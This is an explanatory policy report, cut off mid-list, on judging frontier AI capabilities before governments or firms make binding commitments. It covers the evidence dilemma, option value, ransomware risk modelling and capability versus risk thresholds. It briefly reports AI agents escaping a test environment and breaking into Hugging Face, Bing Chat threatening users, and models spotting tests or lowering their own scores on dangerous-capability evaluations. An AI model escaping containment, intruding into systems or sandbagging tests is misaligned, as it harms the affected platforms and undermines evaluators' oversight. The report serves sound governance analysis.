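# Assessing Frontier AI Capabilities Before Making Binding Commitments

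## What does it mean to assess AI capabilities before committing?

Assessing frontier AI before committing means working out what the most capable AI systems can do, and what harm could follow, before a government or company binds itself to a rule about them. The rule may be a clause in a treaty, a section of a statute or a line in a contract. In each case, somebody promises to do something, such as withholding a model or letting inspectors in, because of a belief about what the technology can do. If that belief is wrong, the promise guards against the wrong danger, or imposes a heavy burden without guarding against any. Such mistakes are easy to make because new models arrive every few months and a treaty can take years to negotiate.

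The question became pressing in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed break-ins by their own systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Governments have begun to call for compulsory testing, including those of the 20 countries whose leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of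 Finland published in September. In the United States, government testing before release is still voluntary under an executive order of 2 June, but a bill introduced on 10 November would require it, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Continuous independent evaluation is among the leading proposals for the Congress that Democrats will control from January, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

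A few bodies supply most of the evidence. National AI institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced AI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives a newer name for the US center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Nine countries and the EU develop shared testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), and AISI summarised the Network's discussions in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The International AI Safety Report, written by independent writers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the research on capabilities and risks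 without recommending policies. The latest edition is Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and will publish their first full report in 2027, according to the UN (2026). Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the models, run the first tests on them and hold most of the information.

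Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, reviewed public information on 24 countries. They found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification, the skills needed to assess AI capabilities.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models, and agents built on them, at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and an agent can plan and carry out work in several steps, using tools, with little supervision. GPT-6.2 Astra was frontier AI in December 2026, but the definition is meant to cover different systems as capabilities advance. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also define the frontier by capability and set no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train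 it.

Legislators tend to prefer criteria they can check in a company's accounts. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This test is easy to apply, but read literally, the revenue condition would exclude a model in its first months on sale, when it is most likely to be at the frontier.

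A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up to do its best, as distinct from what it usually does. AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do. AISI warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as they are in public use.

A test, or evaluation, is a defined procedure that measures one capability or behaviour. Zero Energy, the test that the Astra models solved, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The model has to break into the network without human help. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A benchmark is a standardised test, usually a fixed set of tasks with a score.

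Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools and further training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's description of its method. The company uses the most powerful system settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best supporting software available. If it plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it should also try retraining the model, because an attacker could. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better techniques keep appearing.

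Unlike a score, an assessment is an overall judgement that combines evidence from tests, trials, forecasts, incidents and expert knowledge. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British businesses' networks could be open to compromise, and it advised firms to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, Engadget reported. No real business took part in the test, so the centre had to combine the result with other knowledge of how well British firms protect themselves.

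A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Examples include the guardrails that stop the public versions of the Astra models from helping with cyberattacks, limits on who may use a model, and locks on the servers that store it.

### Three kinds of commitment, and what it costs to break them

A binding commitment is a promise with a legal or contractual consequence for whoever breaks it, such as a duty to report accidents with a fine for failing to report them. A pledge at a summit is not binding because it carries no such consequence.

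Treaties bind states to one another. A state that breaks a treaty owes the others reparation, and after a serious breach they may be entitled to suspend their own obligations or end the treaty. But an international court can rule only where the states have accepted its jurisdiction, so in practice the consequences are mostly retaliation and the other parties' freedom to stop complying too. For frontier AI, losing the others' compliance could be the more serious consequence, because a state that resumes risky development gives its rivals a reason to resume theirs.

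Domestic law and regulation bind companies, which usually lose money or market access if they breach them. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Kill Switch Act, still in committee, would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or stop a system. For the smallest operators the bill would cover, 25 days of defiance would bring penalties equal to a year's revenue from the system. The American AI Security Act, the November bill on compulsory testing, would instead restrict deployment. A developer would give the National Security Agency access to a model for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and could generally deploy it only after acting on the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk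 notes that the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so a slow assessment would also have consequences for the government.

Developers also make promises of their own. If the promise is in a contract with a customer or a government agency, the other side can sue for damages or end the contract. A safety policy that a company only publishes usually can't be enforced this way and counts as voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a single page in which the heads of six technology companies agreed to risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. Breaking it would embarrass a company and perhaps bring a stricter law closer. Canada joined a similar voluntary declaration in November. In the Global News article *Canada joins AI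 safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the declaration's content but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

One advantage of voluntary promises is that their makers can correct them quickly. A company can rewrite its policy in a week, while a legislature needs a majority to change a law and the parties to a treaty need each other's consent to amend it. A bad assessment therefore does the most lasting damage when it leads to commitments that are hard to change.

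### Seven steps

The work surrounding a commitment has seven steps. For example, a legislature might be considering whether to restrict AI models that can break into company networks.

1. Frame the decision. The legislature settles who would have to do what, and how soon it must decide. The Network's members hold to the same principle for single tests: evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop anything.

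2. Model the risk. A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. Here an attacker obtains a capable model, gets round its safeguards, enters a company's network, takes control before anyone reacts, and steals or destroys something. The Network's members left open whether evaluations should use risk models, AISI reported, since some of them, such as runs on public benchmarks, do not measure risk. A commitment does need one, because its whole purpose is to break the chain somewhere.

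3. Measure. Testers look for the links in the chain on which evidence is missing. Zero Energy covers the takeover of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that were not cut short, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A different kind of study would measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the means they already had.

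4. Interpret. The simulated network had no human defenders, the models had no safeguards, and a setup error started them further inside the network than the researchers had intended. A real attack would be harder on all three counts. Against that, AISI calls its result a floor: the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before, and it believes they can probably do more than it measured.

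5. Agree. Those who will write the rule and those who will live under it need a common reading of the evidence. OpenAI, AISI and a foreign government could look at the same 23 successful runs and differ widely on how near a real attack is.

6. Commit. Many proposals take the form of an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a capability threshold (a stated level of capability), the developer must put a named safeguard in place. A risk threshold is different, a level of expected harm, or of its probability, that nobody may exceed.

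7. Review. The rule needs a date or an event that reopens it. AISI already plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

Suppose the legislature had committed as soon as it had a measurement, without interpreting it first. In the autumn of 2026 it passes a law that bars developers from offering a model that solves Zero Energy until they have installed certain new safeguards. On AISI's own forecast, developers have until at least 2027 to build them. Then GPT-6.2 Astra solves the test the first time AISI uses it, in just over five hours on its fastest run, and the duty applies immediately, before any of the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that a run that began inside the network by mistake does not count. And if every later frontier model also solves the test, regulators can no longer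 use it to decide which models need stricter treatment. A legislature that had interpreted the result and planned for review would have tied the duty to the capability itself (taking over a well-secured network without human help) and let the assessor replace the test when it became too easy.

No law depends on Zero Energy, but the AI Kill Switch Act has a comparable gap between the risk and the text. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, but only if the incidents occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems offered to third parties. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill as introduced would therefore apparently not have required a report of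 the event that prompted it. The testing exemption has a sensible motive, since testers stage attacks all the time and nobody wants a report on each, but tracing the breach step by step before drafting would have exposed the problem.

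## When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile when that evidence could change the decision and little harm becomes unavoidable in the meantime. Both conditions are hard to check for frontier AI, and the two main international reports on the subject call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to AI capabilities changing quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk entrenching ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts more weight on the risk of waiting. The panel writes that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but by the time it exists,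 it might be too late to make those decisions. The United Nations' *AI explained*, a summary for general readers, describes a slightly different problem, in which the technology has moved on by the time there is enough data.

A government can protect people while it waits for evidence that will arrive late. But if the evidence will soon be out of date, the government has to keep measuring, because no single study will settle the matter. The United Nations panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", partly because incident reports and usage data can supply evidence after a system's release.

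In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this problem as the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when a technology can still be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, restated this as a formal argument that a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late one, when change is difficult, and that both have undesirable consequences. This version assumes that there is no stage in between. If there is a period when some evidence has arrived and change is still easy, governments can try to make it last longer.

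Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and taking decisions in small steps. He also preferred choices with a low "control cost", his term for what it costs to remedy a mistaken decision. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if they turn out to be wrong. He expected competition between firms or states to make this harder, because rivals tend to refine the approach they already use and stop looking for others. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence.

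### Option value

Anyone who makes an irreversible decision now loses the chance to make it later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance "option value". A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer withhold them, and a country that joins a treaty it cannot leave can no longer hold out for a better one.

Option value can favour either delay or early action. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. Money spent on complying with a policy can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. For example, a power station that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be fairly harmless. Environmental damage is often permanent too, which is a reason to act now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses both effects because it compares acting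 now with never acting. Both matter more when uncertainty is greater and when it clears up faster. With frontier AI, there is a lot of uncertainty and new evidence arrives every few months.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example of how a small change in one assumption can reverse the decision to wait. A policy would end emissions of a pollutant at a one-off cost of $2 billion. Adopting it today would leave society $0.5 billion better off than never adopting it. In ten years, everyone will know whether each ton does half as much damage as they now expect or one and a half times as much, which are equally likely. If the damage is at the lower figure, the policy isn't worth its cost. If 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year, waiting the ten years is better than acting now by $87 million. If only 1% disappears, the damage lasts longer,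 and acting now is better by $162 million.

Greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. When Pindyck widened the range of possible damage but kept the average the same, the gain from waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million, because a mild outcome would now make the early policy a bigger mistake. But he assumed that damage rises in proportion to pollution. If damage may instead jump at an unknown tipping point, he thinks policy should lean towards earlier and stronger action, though he offers no formula for how far.

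### A worked example

The same reasoning works for an AI capability. The figures here are invented and the units are arbitrary.

A hypothetical new model has a capability that is dangerous with probability 0.2. If it is dangerous and nobody guards against it, it will do harm of 100. A safeguard that prevents all the harm costs 10, which can't be recovered. A study of whether the capability is dangerous gives the right answer only 90% of the time, whether the capability is dangerous or safe. The share of the harm that would occur during the study is d.

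Never acting leads to an average loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Committing to the safeguard now leads to a loss of 10 whatever the truth is, so a government with only these two choices should commit.

The study adds two more choices. The government can wait for the result without protection, or it can pay 2 for a temporary safeguard that prevents all harm while the study lasts. In both cases it installs the full safeguard if the result is a warning and does nothing more if the result is an all-clear. There are four possible outcomes:

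| Truth and result | Probability | Cost of waiting unguarded | Cost after a temporary safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, warning | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 100d + 10 | 10 |
| Dangerous, all-clear | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 100 | 100(1 − d) |
| Safe, warning | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe, all-clear | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The average cost is the sum of each cost multiplied by its probability. For waiting without a safeguard, this is 18d + 1.8 + 2 + 0.8, or 4.6 + 18d. With the temporary safeguard, it is 1.8 + 2(1 − d) + 0.8, or 4.6 − 2d, plus 2 for the safeguard itself, for a total of 6.6 − 2d. This total falls as d rises because the safeguard has already prevented more of the harm, so less can follow from a mistaken all-clear.

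Unguarded waiting has the smallest loss only when d is below 0.10, where its loss of 4.6 + 18d is less than the temporary safeguard's 6.6 − 2d. When d is above 0.30, the loss from unguarded waiting exceeds 10, which is worse than committing now. The temporary safeguard's loss is never more than 6.6, so it is better than committing now at every value of d.

That last result depends on the temporary safeguard being cheap. If it cost more than 5.4 + 2d instead of 2, committing now would be better. A short delay before release, like the 30-day hold in the American AI Security Act, could serve as a cheap safeguard, though the developer would lose some sales. A temporary safeguard is likely to cost more once a model is widely used, because customers will depend on the model by then.

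### Which inputs are least known?

For frontier AI, the cost of a safeguard is probably the best known of these inputs, since developers can estimate what it would take to restrict access or secure their servers. The probability of danger, the size of the harm and d are the least known. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence about risks from future capabilities comes largely from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

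Changing the probability alone can reverse the answer. At 0.02, the expected harm from never acting is only 2, so neither committing now nor the temporary safeguard is worth its cost. At 0.5, committing now beats unguarded waiting whenever d is above zero, and it beats the temporary safeguard unless d is above 0.4. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject attempts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do) because there are no past data to calibrate them. This is a fair objection to false precision, but a government must still choose whether to act, even without an estimate. If it never acts, it behaves as if the probability were below 0.1, the point at which the safeguard's cost equals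 the expected harm.

The value of d depends on more than the length of the study, because it should also count harm that happens later but becomes unavoidable during the study. The clearest case is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall these models after release. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model during the study, d is close to 1 and waiting is about as bad as never acting. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw or restrict the model, so d may be much lower.

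Responding to a study's result also takes time. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, raised the concern in a commentary on calls for evidence-based policy that legislators may be too late if they wait for a warning and then need another 24 months to pass a law. If the harm would fall evenly over five years, a six-month study with powers ready to use gives a d of 0.10, and the cost of unguarded waiting is 6.4. If the legislature starts drafting only when the result is in and takes 24 months, d rises to 0.50 and the cost to 13.6.

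The study's accuracy is also uncertain, and it may err mostly by missing dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The United Nations panel adds that a model could lower its own scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, with or without human instructions to do so. Suppose the study detects a dangerous capability only 60% of the time but still clears a safe one 90% of the time. The expected loss from unguarded waiting is then 10 + 12d. Even if no harm occurred during the study, waiting for it would be no better than committing now.

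### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Politicians and researchers have argued since 2024 about how much evidence AI rules need. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for advanced AI models, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems.

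Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and his co-authors developed the idea into a programme in which scientific understanding would inform policy and policy would produce evidence. In 2024 they wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. By 2025 their proposals for producing evidence included incentives to test models before release, compulsory disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for independent researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith.

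Casper and colleagues answered the 2024 version. They accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that a policy based only on existing evidence will neglect some risks, because the evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. There is also no data on unprecedented accidents before they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues also worry about the motives behind calls for more evidence, because the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that it did not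 disclose. A later version disclosed several such ties. These ties don't make the article's argument wrong, but they are a reason to read it carefully.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (for example, by banning a use), from process rules, which limit how developers go about it (for example, by requiring them to register a model or report an accident). They concede that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including risk assessments by independent third parties and protection for whistleblowers. They found that in February 2025 the UK had met only one, by setting up a government institute. They want these rules to be compulsory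 because companies have a reason to keep quiet about dangers. Lawyers advise companies to avoid written records of dangers, which an opponent could use in court.

Both sides want more testing, disclosure and incident reporting, so they are closer than their titles suggest, but they differ over how much proof a substantive rule needs. In the worked example, a warning from the study raises the probability that the capability is dangerous from 20% to 69% (0.18 out of 0.26). A government that demanded 95% certainty would not act on that warning. A second warning, from an independent study of the same quality, could raise the probability to 95%, but more of the harm would occur in the meantime. Yet a safeguard that costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100 is worth installing at any probability above 10%. So Casper and colleagues are right that a high standard can amount to delay. Bommasani and his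 co-authors are also right if "highly committal" means expensive, because a safeguard that cost 80 would need a probability above 80%, and one warning would not be enough. The standard of proof should rise with the cost of the measure relative to the harm it prevents.

The example also supports the argument for rules that produce evidence. Without the study, the government's best choice is to commit now, at a cost of 10. With the study, its best choice costs at most 6.4. A rule that makes the study possible is therefore worth having if it costs less than 3.6 and the study would not have happened otherwise. Some studies happen without such a rule. For example, AISI ran Zero Energy on OpenAI's models although no UK law compels developers to submit to such tests. But developers can withdraw voluntary access, and it gives outsiders little say over what they can examine.

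### The case against early rules

One argument against acting early is lock-in. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility make environmental policies hard to undo, and that this effect is often larger than that of irreversible damage. In the example, an early commitment costs 10 because none of the money can be recovered. Pindyck also considers partly reversible policies, and the same idea applies here. Suppose the government commits now but drops the safeguard if the study shows no danger. If it could then recover about 73% of the cost, the early commitment would do as well as the temporary safeguard. Lock-in is therefore a much stronger argument against permanent rules than against rules that are cheap to repeal.

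High costs also count against an early substantive rule and in favour of finding out more. Opponents of SB 1047 in Congress feared that it would damage American competitiveness. If the safeguard in the example costs 25, committing now is worse than never acting. But the study is still worth waiting for with a temporary safeguard in place, because that costs 10.5 − 2d, about half the cost of never acting. Casper and colleagues say that process rules are usually much less burdensome, and that leading developers have already promised to take even the most demanding steps the paper proposes. That answers the objection for large companies, but a small developer that has made no such promise would face a new expense.

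Early rules may also target the wrong thing. Many use the computing power or money spent on training as a proxy for risk, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that both can be poor proxies. The United Nations panel found dozens of governance instruments in use, but their effectiveness is rarely measured. If the safeguard in the example stops only half the harm, committing now costs 10 for the safeguard and 10 for the remaining harm, the same 20 as never acting. If the study would also show how to build a safeguard that works, waiting without a safeguard is better than committing now as long as d is below about 0.86. Waiting has a large advantage here because the government does not yet know what to do.

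Casper and colleagues consider this risk negligible for process rules, because a badly drawn threshold only means that some companies do more paperwork than legislators intended. They also reject the fear that process rules lead to overregulation, since policymakers would pass stricter laws only if the new information persuaded them. But a badly drawn process rule can also miss the evidence it was meant to collect. The reporting duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would apparently have missed the Hugging Face breach. Legislators can pass process rules before they know how dangerous a capability is, but they need a fairly clear idea of which events and systems would reveal the danger.

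## What has to be known before a commitment can be written?

Before a government drafts a commitment on an AI capability, it needs a risk model to show where a rule could interrupt the path to harm. A quantitative risk model of AI misuse can estimate the expected harm per year by multiplying four numbers: how many people would attempt the harm, how many times a year each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. To find the harm that AI adds, modellers calculate this figure for a baseline world without AI, then for a world where the attackers have the AI system, and take the difference.

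Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models of this kind for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The one they published in full covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms through flaws in web software, steal data, encrypt files and demand payment. It is a good test case for an AI system that finds software flaws, because these gangs already depend on such flaws.

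### From the attacker to the damage

Police and intelligence analysts are best placed to know who would cause the harm. Murray and colleagues estimated that there were about ten of these gangs. They started from about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger criminal operators. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs and that 40% of the gangs attacked firms of the right size. They then narrowed the count using published figures that 40% of attacks used a second form of extortion and 29% began with a software flaw. An analyst with seized servers or informants could replace several of these assumptions with facts, which a machine-learning engineer could not do from knowledge of the AI system.

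Security practitioners are the people to ask about what stops the gangs now. Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, to divide the attack into steps, nine of which can fail, and had a cybersecurity expert review their estimates. They put a gang's chance of getting in at 60%, of running its software once inside at 50%, of gaining an administrator's powers at 70%, and of spreading to the other machines it needs at 65%. The remaining five steps each succeed 80% to 90% of the time. Because the gang has to get through all nine, only 6.4% of attacks work. For a biological weapon, the people to ask are scientists who have done the laboratory work and know where beginners fail.

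The AI system may remove only one of these obstacles. A perfect flaw-finder would raise the chance of entry from 60% to 100%, but the chance of overall success only to 10.7%, because the other eight steps would still defeat most attacks. The number of attacks might not rise, because many small firms are slow to fix known flaws and the gangs already run out of working hours before they run out of targets. But for a large company that fixes known flaws promptly, an unknown flaw may be the one thing its attackers lack, and the same AI capability could then do far more harm. Machine-learning staff can establish that a system finds flaws, but only someone who has attacked or defended real networks can judge whether a shortage of flaws was holding attackers back.

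*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to look for bottlenecks. A study by Rodriguez and colleagues treated any step that needed at least 10% of an attack's resources as a bottleneck, then measured how much AI cut the cost of that step.

Uplift depends on what attackers could already do. Free tools for exploiting known flaws are easy to get, so an AI system that finds only the flaws those tools cover provides very little uplift. Controlled trials that compare people with and without AI would be the best evidence, but they are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers. Murray and colleagues instead asked nine cybersecurity experts about ransomware gangs. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence, then revised these answers after discussing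 them with the others. Statisticians are needed here because experts can still be poor judges of probability. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

Economists have to put a price on the harm. The ransomware model uses $0.8 million per successful attack, about $650,000 for recovery plus an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay. Totals for all cybercrime vary much more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in 2024, but it counted only losses that victims reported to it, while the larger figure also includes unreported crime and spending on defence. An extra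 $1 billion of damage would raise the FBI's figure by 6% and the worldwide estimate by 0.2%, so the choice of baseline can determine whether an AI system looks alarming.

The last thing to assess is the safeguards that could prevent the harm. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities, since determined people still get round the safeguards on frontier models. If safeguards worked better, the risk model would need a fifth number, the chance that an attacker gets access. Anterola and colleagues include a similar factor. They set the added harm at 1 for a system that the public can reach through the developer's servers, then lower it for restricted access and raise it for open weights. These adjustments are their own illustrative assumptions. Security engineers and machine-learning staff could supply better ones by testing how well the access limits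 hold.

Lawyers then have to make sure a rule's wording fits the harm. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion, which Anterola and colleagues note must come from a single incident. In the ransomware model, 128 successful attacks a year cost a total of $102 million. If AI multiplied the number of attacks by 50, the total would pass $5 billion, but no single attack would come close to the $1 billion threshold.

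### Which numbers are measured and which are guessed?

The four factors in the ransomware model rest on evidence of very different quality. In the baseline without AI, they are:

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 | Mostly guessed, with some survey data |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | Guessed from working hours, past successes and the income a gang needs |
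| Chance of success | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% | Expert judgement on nine steps |
| Damage per success | $0.35m | $0.8m | $1.9m | Surveys of victims, adjusted by assumption |
| Harm per year | $29,000 | $102m | $16bn | Product of the four |

The low and high totals are far too extreme to use as forecasts, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each of four estimates could be off by a factor of 3 either way. If all four erred in the same direction, their product would be off by a factor of 81. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the comparable figure would be a factor of 9. Real errors fall in between because they often share a cause. For example, if the gangs are more skilled than expected, the model's estimates of their attempts and their success rate will both be too low.

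Murray and colleagues used scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks to add AI to the baseline. The scores are measurements, but using them to estimate a gang's chance of getting into a real firm requires judgement. The researchers then drew a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the values and repeated this 100,000 times. With the best AI of October 2025, 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.75 billion a year.

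Those results come from simulated experts, not the nine human ones. An AI model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered in the role of five different security professionals. The human experts expected much larger increases in risk from AI, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Both groups were judging systems much weaker than the ones that solved Zero Energy.

An estimate of the harm an AI system would add can depend heavily on its weakest number. One example is a system that reliably finds flaws in web software, though the changes to the baseline here are invented. Testers measure how many flaws the system finds, and security experts use the result to estimate that a gang's chance of breaking in would rise from 60% to 90%. Someone also has to guess how many new gangs would form because the work is easier, and here the guess is ten. Expected harm then rises from $102 million to $307 million a year,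 so the AI adds $205 million. If no new gangs formed, it would add only $51 million. Most of the added harm therefore depends on the guess, which further testing of the AI system would not improve.

Defenders could change the result again. If firms used the same system to repair their software and the chance of entry fell to 30%, the ten new gangs would only bring the harm back to $102 million. Murray and colleagues left out such reactions because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sketches a way to include these reactions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. In its example, the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on both the AI's writing skill and the firm's email filters. The network is only an illustration so far, and experts still have to supply the probabilities.

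Quantitative risk modelling has not yet produced figures that a legislator could put in a law. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Comparisons between scenarios are more useful, though they also need checking. AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine cyber scenarios and appeared to lower it in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. For now, the main benefit of the modelling is that people who disagree about a risk can see which number they disagree about.

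### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds?

In other dangerous industries, regulators often state how much risk they will accept. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not happen more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds deal directly with the harm society cares about and make it harder for a company to decide, once it has a model to sell, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. But capabilities are easier to test than risk is to estimate. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a risk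 threshold has a reason to produce low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then uses a risk model to work out which capabilities would take the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. After that, it makes its decisions mainly by capability. (They would use a third kind of threshold, the computing power spent on training, only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.)

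Suppose a regulator decides that no AI system should add more than $100 million a year to ransomware damage at small firms. On the invented figures, the flaw-finding system adds $205 million, so its capability should trigger a duty to install safeguards. If the added damage falls in proportion to access, a safeguard that keeps out 60% of the gangs would cut that to $82 million. The regulator can then base the rule on whether a system can find flaws of a stated difficulty, which testers can check, instead of estimating the damage for every new model.

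Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to play a larger part once risk estimates improved, but the work of 2025 and 2026 has not yet improved them enough. An estimate ranging from $9 million to $1.75 billion would include most thresholds that a regulator might choose for this kind of harm, so a developer and its critics could both cite it in their favor.

The method still leaves open which capabilities deserve a commitment at all. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the word "tripwire" for a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards, and suggests five tests for choosing one:

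1. There is a plausible way for the capability to cause harm beyond the risks that society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk could require safeguards that are difficult to put in place. If they are cheap and quick, developers can simply install them.
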